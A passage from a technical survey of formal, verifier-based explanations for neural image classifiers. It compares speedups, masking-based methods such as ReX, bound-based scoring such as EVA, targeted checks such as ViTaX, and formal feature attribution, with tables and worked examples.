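| MNIST, convolutional | 439.2 | 398.9 | 46.3 | 51.5 | 42.0 |
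| GTSRB, fully connected | 614.9 | 488.0 | 233.8 | 286.6 | 149.7 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 1,897.6 | 1,312.7 | 394.0 | 466.4 | 251.0 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 438.0 | 357.7 | 292.2 | 383.5 | 238.8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1,617.0 | 1,033.5 | 448.2 | 567.8 | 371.1 |

On the convolutional MNIST network, ranking and binary search together cut the time from 439.2 to 46.3 seconds, and nearly all of the saving comes from binary search. Ranking saves 9% to 12% on the MNIST networks and 18% to 36% on the others. The larger saving on the others fits how ranking works, since explanations of colour images are larger and more of their verifier calls end in a failed proof.

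Binary search helps most on the network with the smallest explanations relative to the image (105.7 of 784 pixels), as the example with eight features suggests. Size isn't the only factor, because binary search is still 3.3 times as fast as testing pixels one at a time on the convolutional GTSRB network, where more than half of the pixels stay fixed. In each dataset, the speedup is larger for the convolutional network than for the fully connected one, perhaps because individual proofs take longer on the convolutional network and one batch replaces many of them.

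The average sizes are consistent with the argument about order. Binary search left them unchanged on all six networks, with both orders. With the older order, QuickXplain reduced the explanations for the fully connected GTSRB network from 529.4 to 485.0 pixels, but took 23% longer than binary search. The VeriX+ order with binary search gave 333.6 pixels in much less time. With that order, QuickXplain removes less than one additional pixel on average and takes 13% to 33% longer, so there is little reason to choose it.

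### Reusing work from earlier calls

Consecutive calls to the verifier solve almost the same problem, with one more pixel free in the later call. FaVeX, the system by De Palma and colleagues, therefore reuses two results from the previous call. It starts from the cases into which the verifier split the previous problem. It also takes the altered picture that came closest to changing the class and looks for a counterexample by changing only the new pixel. This search covers a tiny but promising part of the allowed changes.

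FaVeX begins with binary search and gives each batch call a tenth of the normal time limit. Once a pixel tested on its own fails, FaVeX tests one pixel at a time for the rest of the run, because long stretches of removable pixels are unlikely by then.

The table compares average running time per image, in seconds, with the same verifier throughout. The CNN-3 and CNN-7 rows give times for verifier-optimal explanations, a variant described below.

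| Dataset and network | One by one | Binary search | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC-10x2 | 182.62 | 65.21 | 21.21 |
| GTSRB, FC-10x2 | 518.34 | 345.48 | 26.08 |
| MNIST, FC-50x2 | 243.38 | 146.45 | 48.16 |
| GTSRB, FC-50x2 | 688.24 | 476.55 | 30.48 |
| CIFAR-10, FC-50x2 | 468.23 | 197.55 | 13.92 |
| MNIST, CNN-3 | 1,164.89 | 1,026.67 | 612.75 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-3 | 1,287.96 | 1,367.25 | 1,150.82 |
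| MNIST, CNN-7 | 7,979.61 | 9,165.06 | 4,446.53 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-7 | 6,868.53 | 8,284.12 | 6,532.98 |

On the small networks, most of the gain comes from the narrow search for counterexamples. For GTSRB on FC-50x2, reusing the cases cuts the running time of binary search from 476.55 to 275.47 seconds, the narrow search cuts it to 55.40, and switching to single pixels cuts it to 30.48. On the convolutional networks, reusing cases makes almost no difference. De Palma and colleagues suspect that with so many neurons, a split that helped in one call is unlikely to help in the next.

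Binary search alone was slower than testing single pixels in three of the four convolutional runs. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the size of the explanations, which forces the search to split most batches down to single pixels. The GTSRB result from VeriX+ shows that a large explanation doesn't always have this effect. The time that a failed batch takes probably matters too. The search loses little time if the verifier quickly finds a counterexample, but much more if the verifier reaches its time limit without an answer.

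### Explaining a smaller network first

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* makes each verifier call easier by replacing the network with a smaller, abstract one. It merges neurons that behave alike over the allowed changes and tracks the error this introduces. The abstract network therefore outputs a range of scores for each class, which always contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score, the original network's prediction cannot change.

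A toy network in the paper has three inputs between 0 and 1 and three hidden neurons. For the input (0, 1, 1), it gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. The table shows the possible scores when some inputs can take any value from 0 to 1.

| Fixed inputs | Network | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 2 proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | all three neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | yes |
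| 3 | all three neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | no |
| 3 | two neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |

With all three neurons merged, the ranges are wider but still prove that inputs 2 and 3 are sufficient. They are too wide to prove the same for input 3 alone, where the two ranges overlap. The method then refines the abstract network by separating one of the merged neurons, and the proof succeeds. (The toy merges neurons by a shortcut that isn't safe in general. The real construction replaces the contribution of each removed neuron with the range of values it can have.)

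For each pixel, the full algorithm works like this:

1. Build a small abstract network and try to prove that the pixel can be freed. If the proof succeeds, free it.
2. If the proof fails, take a counterexample from the abstract network and run it through the original one. If the class changes there too, the pixel stays fixed.
3. If the class doesn't change, the counterexample is a product of the merging. Refine the abstract network and try again, if necessary until the original network is restored.

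The algorithm starts the next pixel at the level of detail that last sufficed for a proof. Given enough time, it returns the same explanation that the ordinary loop would return if it processed the pixels in the same order.

The results are averages over 100 images per dataset. The time limits for the two size columns were 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB.

| Dataset | Seconds, original network | Seconds, with abstraction | Pixels at time limit, original | Pixels at time limit, with abstraction |
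|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 207.80 | 121.95 | 408.7 | 204.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838.2 | 1,180.5 | 448.7 | 308.2 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 | 10,235 | 502.4 | 230.6 |

Abstraction cuts running time by 41% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on GTSRB. The ordinary loop gave larger explanations because it had tested fewer pixels when time ran out, and every untested pixel counts as fixed. With enough time, both methods would reach the same explanation.

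Refinement is necessary for these results. When the abstract networks kept a constant 10% of the neurons, the MNIST explanations had 507.3 pixels, because merging neurons made many proofs fail. Keeping 90% gave 372.7 pixels, because the calls took too long. The best level without refinement, 50%, gave 285.5 pixels, well above the 204.4 with refinement.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* also recommends looking at the explanations from the coarser stages for a more detailed view of how the network decides. That benefit seems doubtful. A coarse stage keeps extra pixels because the merged network is too imprecise to free them, so those pixels need not reflect anything in the original network. The intermediate explanations are still useful because each one is already sufficient, so a user can stop at any stage.

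### What an "unknown" answer does to the explanation

A pixel whose call ends in "unknown" stays in the explanation, which remains sound but may no longer be minimal.

In the small network with two hidden neurons, for example, bounding the two class scores separately gave a lower bound of −0.2 on the margin. A verifier that stopped there would keep the pixel fixed, although freeing it is safe.

In VeriX, Wu and colleagues measured the effect by running the same sensitivity order with a complete verifier and with DeepPoly, an incomplete method that computes bounds but never splits:

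| Dataset and radius | Pixels, complete | Pixels, incomplete | Seconds, complete | Seconds, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5% | 180.6 | 330.8 | 174.77 | 106.11 |
| GTSRB, 0.5% | 357.0 | 385.2 | 853.91 | 858.39 |

The MNIST explanations grow by 83% when checking is incomplete rather than complete, although the network, radius and order are the same. The verifier matters more than the order here. A random order with complete checking gave 294.2 pixels, fewer than the sensitivity order with incomplete checking. On GTSRB, sizes grow by only 8%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller radius, at which bounds alone are often enough for a proof.

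The size of an explanation therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit, as well as on the network and the pixel order. A claim that one network has smaller explanations than another means little unless both were tested with the same verifier and time limit and had similar numbers of undecided pixels. This also applies to complete verifiers when their time is limited, as in VeriX, which allowed 300 seconds per call.

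Recording why each pixel stayed fixed shows which ones are worth retrying with a longer time limit. An undecided pixel may pass on a second attempt, but one with a counterexample will fail again however long the verifier runs. If every undecided pixel eventually passes or produces a counterexample, the explanation is minimal.

### Verifier-optimal explanations

On large networks, the verifier can leave nearly every failed test undecided. De Palma and colleagues gave the verifier 60 seconds per call on CNN-7. With the standard procedure, it found no counterexample for any of the images they tested, so every pixel in the explanations was undecided.

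As a remedy, they let undecided pixels keep varying in later tests instead of resetting them to their original values. The verifier then searches a larger range of altered pictures, in which counterexamples are easier to find. The program sorts the pixels into freed pixels, pixels with a counterexample, and undecided pixels. The last two groups form the explanation, which De Palma and colleagues call verifier-optimal.

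They illustrate the difference with a small tumour classifier that has nine numerical features. Under the standard procedure, the verifier frees features 1 to 5, finds a counterexample for 6, runs out of time on 7, frees 8 and runs out of time on 9, so the explanation is {6, 7, 9}. Under the new procedure, feature 7 can still vary after its timeout, and the verifier finds counterexamples for 8 and 9. The explanation is then {6, 7, 8, 9}, with only 7 undecided.

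The table shows the results for CNN-7, at a radius of 25% for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10. The averages cover only three images per dataset.

| Dataset and definition | Pixels with a counterexample | Undecided pixels | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0 | 452.00 | 14,318 |
| MNIST, verifier-optimal | 207.33 | 249.33 | 4,447 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0 | 730.67 | 25,487 |
| CIFAR-10, verifier-optimal | 467.00 | 266.33 | 6,533 |

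The new procedure is three to four times as fast, because a counterexample ends a call that would otherwise have run to its limit. But later proofs become harder. Each has to cover all the changes that the verifier has already failed to rule out, so the program can rarely free another pixel after the first undecided one. Even so, the explanations for CNN-7 and the smaller CNN-3 are less than 3% larger than the standard ones.

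Verifier-optimal explanations are as sound as standard ones if the pixels the verifier can't decide stay fixed, along with those that have counterexamples. If the verifier always reaches an answer, the explanation is also minimal in the usual sense.

With a real verifier, the explanation may not be minimal. The counterexample for a pixel may also change undecided pixels, which the finished explanation holds fixed, so it doesn't prove that the pixel has to be in the explanation. This happens with feature 8 in the tumour classifier, which the standard procedure proved can be freed together with features 1 to 5. The formal definition requires that the verifier cannot prove the freed set safe with any further feature added, so the example conflicts with the definition it is meant to illustrate. Retesting each pixel that has a counterexample, with the undecided pixels fixed, would find such features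 but require more verifier calls.

De Palma and colleagues regard the pixels with counterexamples as clearly decisive for the classification. This is correct if the freed and undecided pixels are safe together, because the pixels with counterexamples then form a minimal explanation by themselves. However, the verifier did not determine whether they are. If they are not, a pixel can get a counterexample without having any influence. Suppose the margin is 9.5, changing the freed pixels can reduce it by 9, and the verifier runs out of time on a pixel that can reduce it by another 1. A counterexample exists, but the verifier missed it. Suppose also that the next pixel has no effect on the network. If the verifier finds the missed counterexample while testing this pixel, the pixel is counted as decisive.

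The division also varies with the order. On CIFAR-10, the VeriX+ and α-CROWN orders gave CNN-7 explanations of almost the same size, but 522.00 pixels had counterexamples with VeriX+ and 467.00 with α-CROWN. A map of the pixels with counterexamples is therefore a useful guide to where the class can be changed, but it does not prove that each of those pixels matters. De Palma and colleagues show an MNIST digit on which these pixels outline a recognisable change to the digit.

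Even with these savings, computing an explanation for CNN-7 takes more than an hour, although its training made it unusually easy to verify. For larger classifiers, researchers mostly accept less than a full proof.

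## Partial guarantees for larger classifiers

The quickest way to test a set of pixels is to keep them, paint the rest of the picture one fixed colour, and run the network once to see whether the class stays the same. This works for a network of any size, and even for a commercial model that no verifier could examine because its weights are secret. But it checks only one of infinitely many altered pictures.

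### Causal responsibility

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) presents ReX, a tool built around this test. Its definition of an explanation comes from the theory of actual causality, which studies when one event counts as the cause of another. An explanation is a set of pixels that keeps the class when all other pixels have the masking colour, provided that no smaller part of the set does the same. A pixel's responsibility is 1 divided by the number of pixels in the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation contains it.

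Computing this exactly would mean trying every set of pixels, so ReX estimates it:

1. Cut the picture at random into four rectangles, and run the network on every combination of masked and visible rectangles.
2. Give each rectangle a responsibility, counting rectangles instead of pixels.
3. Take the smallest combination that keeps the class and cut its rectangles into four again, one at a time, leaving the others in the combination visible. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four parts have the same responsibility.
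4. Spread each rectangle's responsibility evenly over its pixels. Do all this from 20 random starting cuts and average the scores.
5. Mask the whole picture, uncover pixels from the highest score to the lowest, and stop as soon as the class returns.

Suppose the two left rectangles together keep the class "bus", neither does so alone, and the right ones contribute nothing. The left rectangles then get a responsibility of 1/2 each, and the right ones get 0. (The paper's pseudocode counts masked rectangles instead of visible ones and would give the left ones 1 each, so anyone who reimplements it should follow the definition.)

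This method again orders the pixels and then tests for sufficiency. The removal loop starts with every pixel fixed and frees the least important ones first, while ReX starts with every pixel masked and restores the most important ones first. The number of network runs grows at most linearly with the number of pixels.

ReX's result is sufficient on the masked picture, but it may not be minimal, because ReX stops at the first success and never checks whether it could mask some of the earlier pixels again.

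The proofs about the removal loop relied on the fact that fixing additional features never breaks a formal guarantee. Masking also lacks this property, because uncovering additional pixels can change the predicted class. In the LIME example with four superpixels, the classifier still labeled the completely black picture a "2", with a margin of 0.5, but uncovering only the small stroke B lowered the margin to −0.5. By the definition above, the explanation of that "2" is the empty set, even though uncovering B alone changes the class.

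In a 2025 version of the same paper, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues start from a stricter condition, that the class must stay the same under every partial masking of the other pixels. They treat this as equivalent to testing one picture with all of those pixels masked. The example with stroke B shows that the two conditions can differ, and ReX checks only the weaker one.

### Results on large networks

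The largest network in the 2026 experiments was ConvNeXt-Large, which has about 198 million parameters and takes colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. No verifier mentioned so far can handle a network close to that size. Chockler and colleagues also ran step 5 on the saliency maps of other methods, so their experiment compares feature orders under the same sufficiency test. The table gives the average explanation size as a share of the picture for ImageNet photographs. Grad-CAM computes a coarse map from gradients at a late layer of the network, RISE averages the class score over many random masks, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with a fit like LIME's.

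| Feature order | ResNet50 | ViT (a transformer) | ConvNeXt-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX gives the smallest explanations on all three networks, partly because it scores pixels with the same kind of masking that the test uses. Chockler and colleagues say their explanations cover 3% to 5% of the image. That is true for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Large, but the transformer's averages on four datasets range from 14% to 22%.

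LIME does much better here than in the comparison by Izza and Marques-Silva, perhaps because it alters the picture in much the same way as this test does, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. KernelSHAP's poor result may be only weak evidence against Shapley values, since using too few samples for the number of features would also produce a nearly random order.

ReX took about 6 seconds per picture, including the extraction of the explanation, and Grad-CAM took about 4.

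One ranking can also lead to several explanations. For a picture of a bus with a person in front of it, the rear tyre alone restored the class, while the front tyre did so only when combined with a small patch of the rear one. For a picture of a starfish, Chockler and colleagues extracted four separate explanations from a single map.

### One masked image or a whole range of changes

A small linear classifier is enough to show how far the two kinds of sufficiency can differ. The picture has three pixels: a white stroke pixel $p = 1$, a black background pixel $q = 0$ and a grey pixel $s = 0.5$. The scores are

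$$f_{\text{two}} = 2p + s, \qquad f_{\text{seven}} = 1 + 4q$$

so "2" wins with a margin of 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. Masking all three pixels in black gives a margin of −1. Uncovering $p$ raises it to 1 and restores the class, whereas uncovering $q$ and $s$ without $p$ doesn't. The explanation on the black background is therefore {$p$}.

If $p$ stays fixed and the other two pixels can each change by up to 0.4, the background pixel can brighten to 0.4, which adds 1.6 to the score of "7". The grey pixel can darken to 0.1, which subtracts 0.4 from the score of "2". Together, these changes reduce the margin to −0.5, so {$p$} is not a formal explanation at this radius.

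The table gives the margin on the black background and the lowest margin within three radii. A positive number means that the fixed pixels are sufficient.

| Fixed pixels | Black background | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.4 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | 0.8 | −1.3 | −5 |
| $p$ | 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −3 |
| $q$ | −1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −1 |
| $p$ and $q$ | 1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1 |

At a radius of 0.4, the only minimal formal explanation is {$q$}, which fails on the black background. The two methods return sets with no pixel in common, but both sets are correct because the methods test different things. Masking finds the pixels the network needs in order to output "2", while the formal explanation gives the pixels that must stay fixed to keep that output.

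$q$ could never have been found with the black mask, because replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing. LIME with black replacement gives a black background a score of zero for the same reason. With this mask, a minimal explanation of an image on a black background therefore never contains a black pixel, even if the network reacts strongly when that pixel brightens.

The formal guarantee implies the masking guarantee only at a radius of 1. The allowed changes then include every possible masking, so a formal explanation also keeps the class under a mask of any colour. The masking guarantee does not imply the formal one at any radius. At a radius of 0.1, the formal explanation is empty, and masking everything outside it in black leaves a black picture, which is not a "2".

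If the network is small enough for a verifier, one call can still check a whole set from ReX. If the proof succeeds, the set is a formal explanation at that radius, though it may be larger than necessary. The same check could work for Anchors explanations, which often failed when other pictures replaced the background.

### Scoring regions with verified bounds

A program can also compute a verifier's bounds without trying to settle the question for every pixel. EVA, the method Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues present in *Don't Lie to Me!* (2023), uses such bounds to score regions of the image.

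Let $B$ be the set of all allowed pictures when every pixel may move within the radius, and let $B_u$ be those in which region $u$ keeps its original values. The adversarial overlap is the furthest that any rival class can get ahead of the predicted class $c$, which is the lowest possible margin with its sign reversed. A verifier gives an upper bound on it from the highest possible score of each rival and the lowest possible score of $c$:

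$$\overline{AO}(B) = \max_{i \neq c} \overline{f_i}(B) - \underline{f_c}(B)$$

The score of a region is the drop in this bound when the region can no longer change:

$$\text{EVA}(u) = \overline{AO}(B) - \overline{AO}(B_u)$$

Fel and colleagues divide each image into a 12 by 12 grid. They run one computation in which everything varies, then one more for each cell to get its score.

The bound-based orders described earlier let one pixel vary and fix the others. EVA fixes one and lets the others vary, so its scores can include interactions. In example two, freeing all four features could lower the margin by 1.3. Fixing $u$ reduces that loss to 0.3, while fixing $v_1$ reduces it only to 1.2. With exact bounds, $u$ therefore scores 1.0 and each of the others scores 0.1. If the removal loop used these scores as its feature order, it would free the other three first and return {$u$}, the minimum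 explanation.

EVA has difficulty with features that can substitute for each other. Suppose the margin is 1, and changing $a$, $b$ or both lowers it by 0.95, while changing each of nine other features lowers it by a further 0.1. Fixing $a$ alone doesn't reduce the worst-case drop, because changing $b$ still lowers the margin by 0.95. The same is true of fixing $b$ alone, so both features score zero. The removal loop would then free $a$ and $b$ first and have to fix the other nine, although fixing only $a$ and $b$ would have been enough.

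EVA guarantees that each bound holds for every allowed picture, including those that random sampling would miss. If $\overline{AO}(B_u)$ is below zero, region $u$ is a formal explanation. The scores have no such guarantee, because the difference between two overestimates can be larger or smaller than the true difference. The bounds are also often loose. With EVA's tightest method on MNIST, the bound with every pixel free averaged 1.55, while a proof needs a value below zero.

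Fel and colleagues compared EVA with ten other saliency methods. One measure was deletion, which tracks how fast the class score falls as pixels are removed in order of importance. Lower is better. EVA scored 0.089 on MNIST, and the next best method scored 0.185. EVA took 1.29 seconds for 500 digits, while a method that searches for counterexamples took 335 seconds.

They also report that tighter bounds give better maps. The tightest bounds did clearly best, but one intermediate method had tighter bounds than plain intervals and did slightly worse on all four quality measures. EVA may gain more from tight bounds than the α-CROWN order did on digits, because EVA lets the other cells vary too.

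For ImageNet, Fel and colleagues used VGG-16, a network with about 138 million parameters, for which these bounds were impractical. They applied random changes to the picture, recorded the lowest and highest output of each neuron in the second-to-last layer, and computed verified bounds only from that layer to the class scores. The recorded ranges are too narrow because sampling almost never reaches the extremes, and they acknowledge that this version does not keep the guarantee.

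A sampled range can fall far short of the true one. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 channel values. If a neuron adds them up, changing each by up to $\epsilon$ can shift its output by up to 150,528$\epsilon$. Independent random changes give a shift with a standard deviation of about 224$\epsilon$, so even a sample three standard deviations out reaches less than half a percent of the largest possible shift. Real neurons don't weight all inputs equally, but the example shows why a sampled range cannot replace a verified one. The ImageNet version took about 65 seconds per picture and had the best score on one of the four measures.

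### One chosen rival class

A proof also becomes easier if it has to rule out only one rival. Some mistakes matter far more than others: a car that takes a "stop" sign for "60 km/h" is in more danger than one that takes it for "no passing". Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), let the user name the dangerous class $t$. Their system, ViTaX, then works in two steps:

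1. Compute the gradient of the score of $t$ and rank the features by its absolute value, largest first.
2. Use binary search to find the longest stretch from the top of the ranking that can vary within the radius without $t$ catching up with the predicted class $c$.

If $A$ is the set of features in that stretch, the verifier has to show that

$$\underline{f_c}(A) > \overline{f_t}(A)$$

where the bounds cover all pictures in which only the features in $A$ change. With 784 pixels, the search takes about ten verifier calls. Wang and colleagues describe the result as an "even if" statement: even if these sensitive pixels change by up to $\epsilon$, the network will not prefer $t$.

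ViTaX therefore highlights the freed features, whereas VeriX highlights the fixed ones. In example one, suppose the margin of 1 is the lead over the chosen rival. ViTaX frees $a$, cannot also free $b$, and returns {$a$}. The removal loop, using the same order, returned the other three features. ViTaX displays the most influential feature, but its guarantee holds only if the other three stay fixed.

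The fixed features may not form a minimal explanation, even against $t$ alone. Suppose the margin is 1 and freeing each of three features can lower it by up to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively. ViTaX frees the first feature, fails to free the second and stops, although it could also have freed the third.

Like the VeriX+ order, this ranking uses the score of only one class, so it can overrate a pixel that raises the scores of $t$ and $c$ equally. Still, Wang and colleagues found that this gradient order used up the lead with fewer pixels than integrated gradients or a random order. This rare measurement of a plain gradient order suggests that the top of the ranking contains influential pixels, but the removal loop depends more on the bottom.

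They report large advantages over VeriX:

| | ViTaX, MNIST | VeriX, MNIST | ViTaX, GTSRB | VeriX, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per picture | 11.89 | 699.91 | 47.23 | 1,536.34 |
| Features highlighted | 121.47 | 472.30 | 30.57 | 764.97 |

ViTaX saves time by proving less than VeriX, which rules out every rival class. Their explanation sizes should not be compared, because ViTaX counts the pixels allowed to vary and VeriX counts the pixels held fixed. On MNIST, ViTaX lets about 121 pixels vary and holds about 663 fixed, while VeriX holds about 472 fixed.

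For the same reason, a smaller set is not a better result for ViTaX. On another MNIST network, the complete verifier Exact Star gave sets averaging 129.66 pixels, and the incomplete verifier Approx-Star gave sets averaging 111.46. Approx-Star's sets were smaller because it failed to prove some of the longer stretches. It took 2.04 seconds instead of 30.71, so the loss may be acceptable.

The condition also doesn't cover the other classes, so the classification of a "stop" sign could change to "no passing" without violating it. Wang and colleagues mention this limit, but their statement that the original classification "persists" is too strong when there are more than two classes.

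ViTaX handled networks with up to 693,802 parameters on MNIST in about a minute per digit, but it used a different solver, CP-Star, for these networks. Wang and colleagues cite a paper on probabilistic robustness analysis for CP-Star, and their appendix does not list CP-Star among the solvers they describe as sound, so it is safest to treat those results as probabilistic. Approx-Star, which is sound, worked on fully connected networks with digits enlarged to 78 by 78 pixels and took about 15 seconds at that size.

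A user who wants a minimal set of pixels that, when fixed, rules out one dangerous class can run the ordinary removal loop and check only that class. On MNIST, this replaces up to nine checks per call with one. It also removes the conflict between rival classes that made ascending order fail in a linear classifier.

### Which guarantee suits which need

| Need | Suitable method | What it guarantees | Largest test |
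|---|---|---|---|
| Find a small set of pixels that restores the class, on a large or secret model | ReX | The class is the same on one masked picture | ConvNeXt-Large, 224 × 224 |
| Rank regions by how much they contribute to a possible change of class | EVA with verified bounds throughout | The bounds cover every allowed change, but the ranking has no guarantee | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 |
| Rank such regions on a large network | EVA with sampled ranges | None | VGG-16, 224 × 224 |
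| Check that changes to the most sensitive pixels cannot cause one dangerous mistake | ViTaX with a sound solver | The chosen class cannot overtake while all other pixels stay fixed | Fully connected networks, 78 × 78 |
| Make that check on a larger network | ViTaX with CP-Star | Probably only a statistical assurance | 693,802 parameters, 28 × 28 |
| Be certain that a set of pixels secures the class against every rival | Removal loop with a sound verifier | No allowed change to the other pixels alters the class | CNN-7, 32 × 32 |

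## Judging whether a formal explanation shows the relevant features

A minimal explanation may omit the pixels a reader cares about most, because an image usually has many minimal explanations and the feature order determines which one is found.

### One explanation among many

In the earlier example with 784 equally influential pixels, any set of 535 pixels is a minimal explanation at a radius of 5%, so there are about $10^{211}$ minimal explanations. The pixels in the explanation differ from the others only in their place in the order.

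*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a loan example. A model approves applicants who are over 20 and want the money for education, or who have a credit score above 700, or who have more than 50,000 in the bank. Someone who meets all these conditions has three minimal explanations: age together with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. If the bank reports only the first, the applicant can't tell whether the credit score played any part, even though that score alone was enough for approval.

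Wu and colleagues found little agreement between explanations of the same real image. They ran VeriX with ten random orders on a "priority road" sign and on a handwritten "0". No pixel was common to the first six explanations of the sign, or to the first eight of the "0". Explanations from random orders covered about 37% of the pixels on average in both datasets. Six random sets of that size would share about three pixels of a sign, and eight would share fewer than one pixel of a digit. This comparison is rough because the averages come from other images, but it suggests that these explanations had hardly any common core.

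Wu and colleagues conclude that a sensible order is necessary. A good order does give smaller explanations, but alternative explanations still exist, so it is risky to call the freed features "irrelevant", as the VeriX papers do. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* describes an explanation of a "forward" sign that contains only the edges of the symbol, and concludes that the pixels inside the symbol are irrelevant. One explanation can't support that conclusion, because an explanation can omit even the most influential feature, as in example one.

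### Relevant and necessary features

A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal explanation, and necessary if it belongs to all of them. Both properties depend on the radius, as the explanations do.

A verifier can find all the necessary features with one call per feature, because a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone, within the radius, can alter the class. If such a change can alter the class, every explanation has to hold the feature fixed. If not, the other features together are sufficient, so they contain a minimal explanation that leaves it out.

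This also means that necessity is not very informative for images. Changing a single pixel by 5% can rarely alter the class, so most images have no necessary pixel. The experiment with random orders confirms this for the "0" and the "priority road" sign, because no pixel appeared in every explanation, and a necessary one would have.

Relevance is harder to check. A feature is relevant if some set of other features is safe to free on its own but not together with that feature. A loop that tests this set first will free all of it and then have to fix the feature. Showing that a feature is irrelevant means ruling out every candidate set, and there are exponentially many.

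For many networks, almost every pixel would probably count as relevant anyway. Suppose the reductions in margin from freeing pixels add up, and freeing one particular pixel reduces the margin by only 0.003. If hundreds of other pixels also have small effects, it is usually possible to free enough of them to leave less than 0.003 of the margin, and the first pixel then has to stay fixed. If nearly all pixels are relevant and none is necessary, neither definition separates the important pixels from the rest, so a useful measure has to be graded.

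Someone looking for bias in a model still needs to know which features are relevant. In the medical example from VeriX, an explanation that contains only the skin lesions proves that varying skin tone within the allowed range can't change this diagnosis while the lesion features stay fixed. But skin tone may belong to another minimal explanation of the same diagnosis.

### Formal feature attribution

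Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, propose counting. If $\mathbb{A}$ is the set of all minimal explanations for a picture, the formal feature attribution of feature $i$ is the share of them that contain it:

$$\text{ffa}(i) = \frac{|\{E \in \mathbb{A} : i \in E\}|}{|\mathbb{A}|}$$

A relevant feature has an attribution above zero, and a necessary one has an attribution of 1. The attributions of all features add up to the average size of a minimal explanation. Yu and colleagues let freed features take any value, but the same formula works when changes to those features are limited to a fixed radius.

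In example one, the minimal explanations are $\{a, b\}$, $\{a, c, d\}$ and $\{b, c, d\}$. Each of the four features is in two of the three explanations and so gets 2/3, although freeing $a$ can lower the margin by more than twice as much as freeing $d$. In example two, the minimal explanations are $\{u\}$ and $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$. Each feature is in only one of the two, so each gets 1/2 and none is necessary.

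The equal values don't reflect the explanations' different sizes. In example two, fixing $u$ alone has the same effect as fixing three other features. Yu and colleagues therefore also define a weighted version, in which each feature in an explanation with $k$ features gets $1/k$ of a point instead of a full point. Biradar and colleagues independently developed the same two measures, but without dividing by the number of explanations. They also add a third measure, the responsibility index, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal explanation that contains the feature. ReX estimates the same formula with masked pictures.

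Another option is to run the removal loop in many random orders and count how often each feature stays fixed. The last column of the table gives this count as a share of all 24 orders.

| Feature | Cost when freed alone | Formal feature attribution | Weighted version | Responsibility | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.28 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| b | 0.7 | 2/3 | 0.28 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
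| c | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.22 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| d | 0.4 | 2/3 | 0.22 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| u | 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1 | 3/4 |
| each v | 0.1 | 1/2 | 0.17 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The last three columns separate $a$ and $b$ from $c$ and $d$, and $u$ from the others, but none separates $a$ from $b$. Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves the list of minimal explanations unchanged, so any measure that uses only the list must treat them alike. Biradar and colleagues make this symmetry one of their axioms. It is reasonable for judging sufficiency, but a reader who wants to know how far each feature can move the margin also needs the costs.

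Counting can even reverse the order of influence. Suppose the margin is 1 and five features have costs that add up: 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. There are five minimal explanations:

- the features with costs 0.7 and 0.4
- the feature with cost 0.7 and any two of the three with cost 0.3 (three explanations)
- the feature with cost 0.4 and all three with cost 0.3

The feature with influence 0.4 is in two of the five explanations, while each feature with influence 0.3 is in three. The less influential features therefore get the higher attribution, 0.6 against 0.4. The weighted version also reverses the order, with 0.18 against 0.15. Responsibility gets the order right, with 1/3 for the less influential features and 1/2 for the more influential one. It never reverses the order in a linear classifier with one rival class, because replacing a fixed feature with a more influential one keeps the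 set sufficient. However, it depends on only one explanation per feature, regardless of how many others there are.

### Computing the attribution

An exact value requires the full list of minimal explanations. Yu and colleagues build the list with the help of contrastive explanations, the minimal sets of features that can change the class when they vary together. Every minimal explanation must share a feature with each of these sets, just as it must include a feature that each counterexample changes. Their program works like this:

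1. Propose a smallest possible set that contains a feature from every minimal explanation found so far, skipping any set that includes a contrastive explanation already on record.
2. Check whether the class can change when only the features in this set vary.
3. If it can, record the set as a contrastive explanation. If it can't, all the other features together are sufficient, so run the removal loop on them to get a new minimal explanation.
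4. Repeat until there are no sets left to propose.

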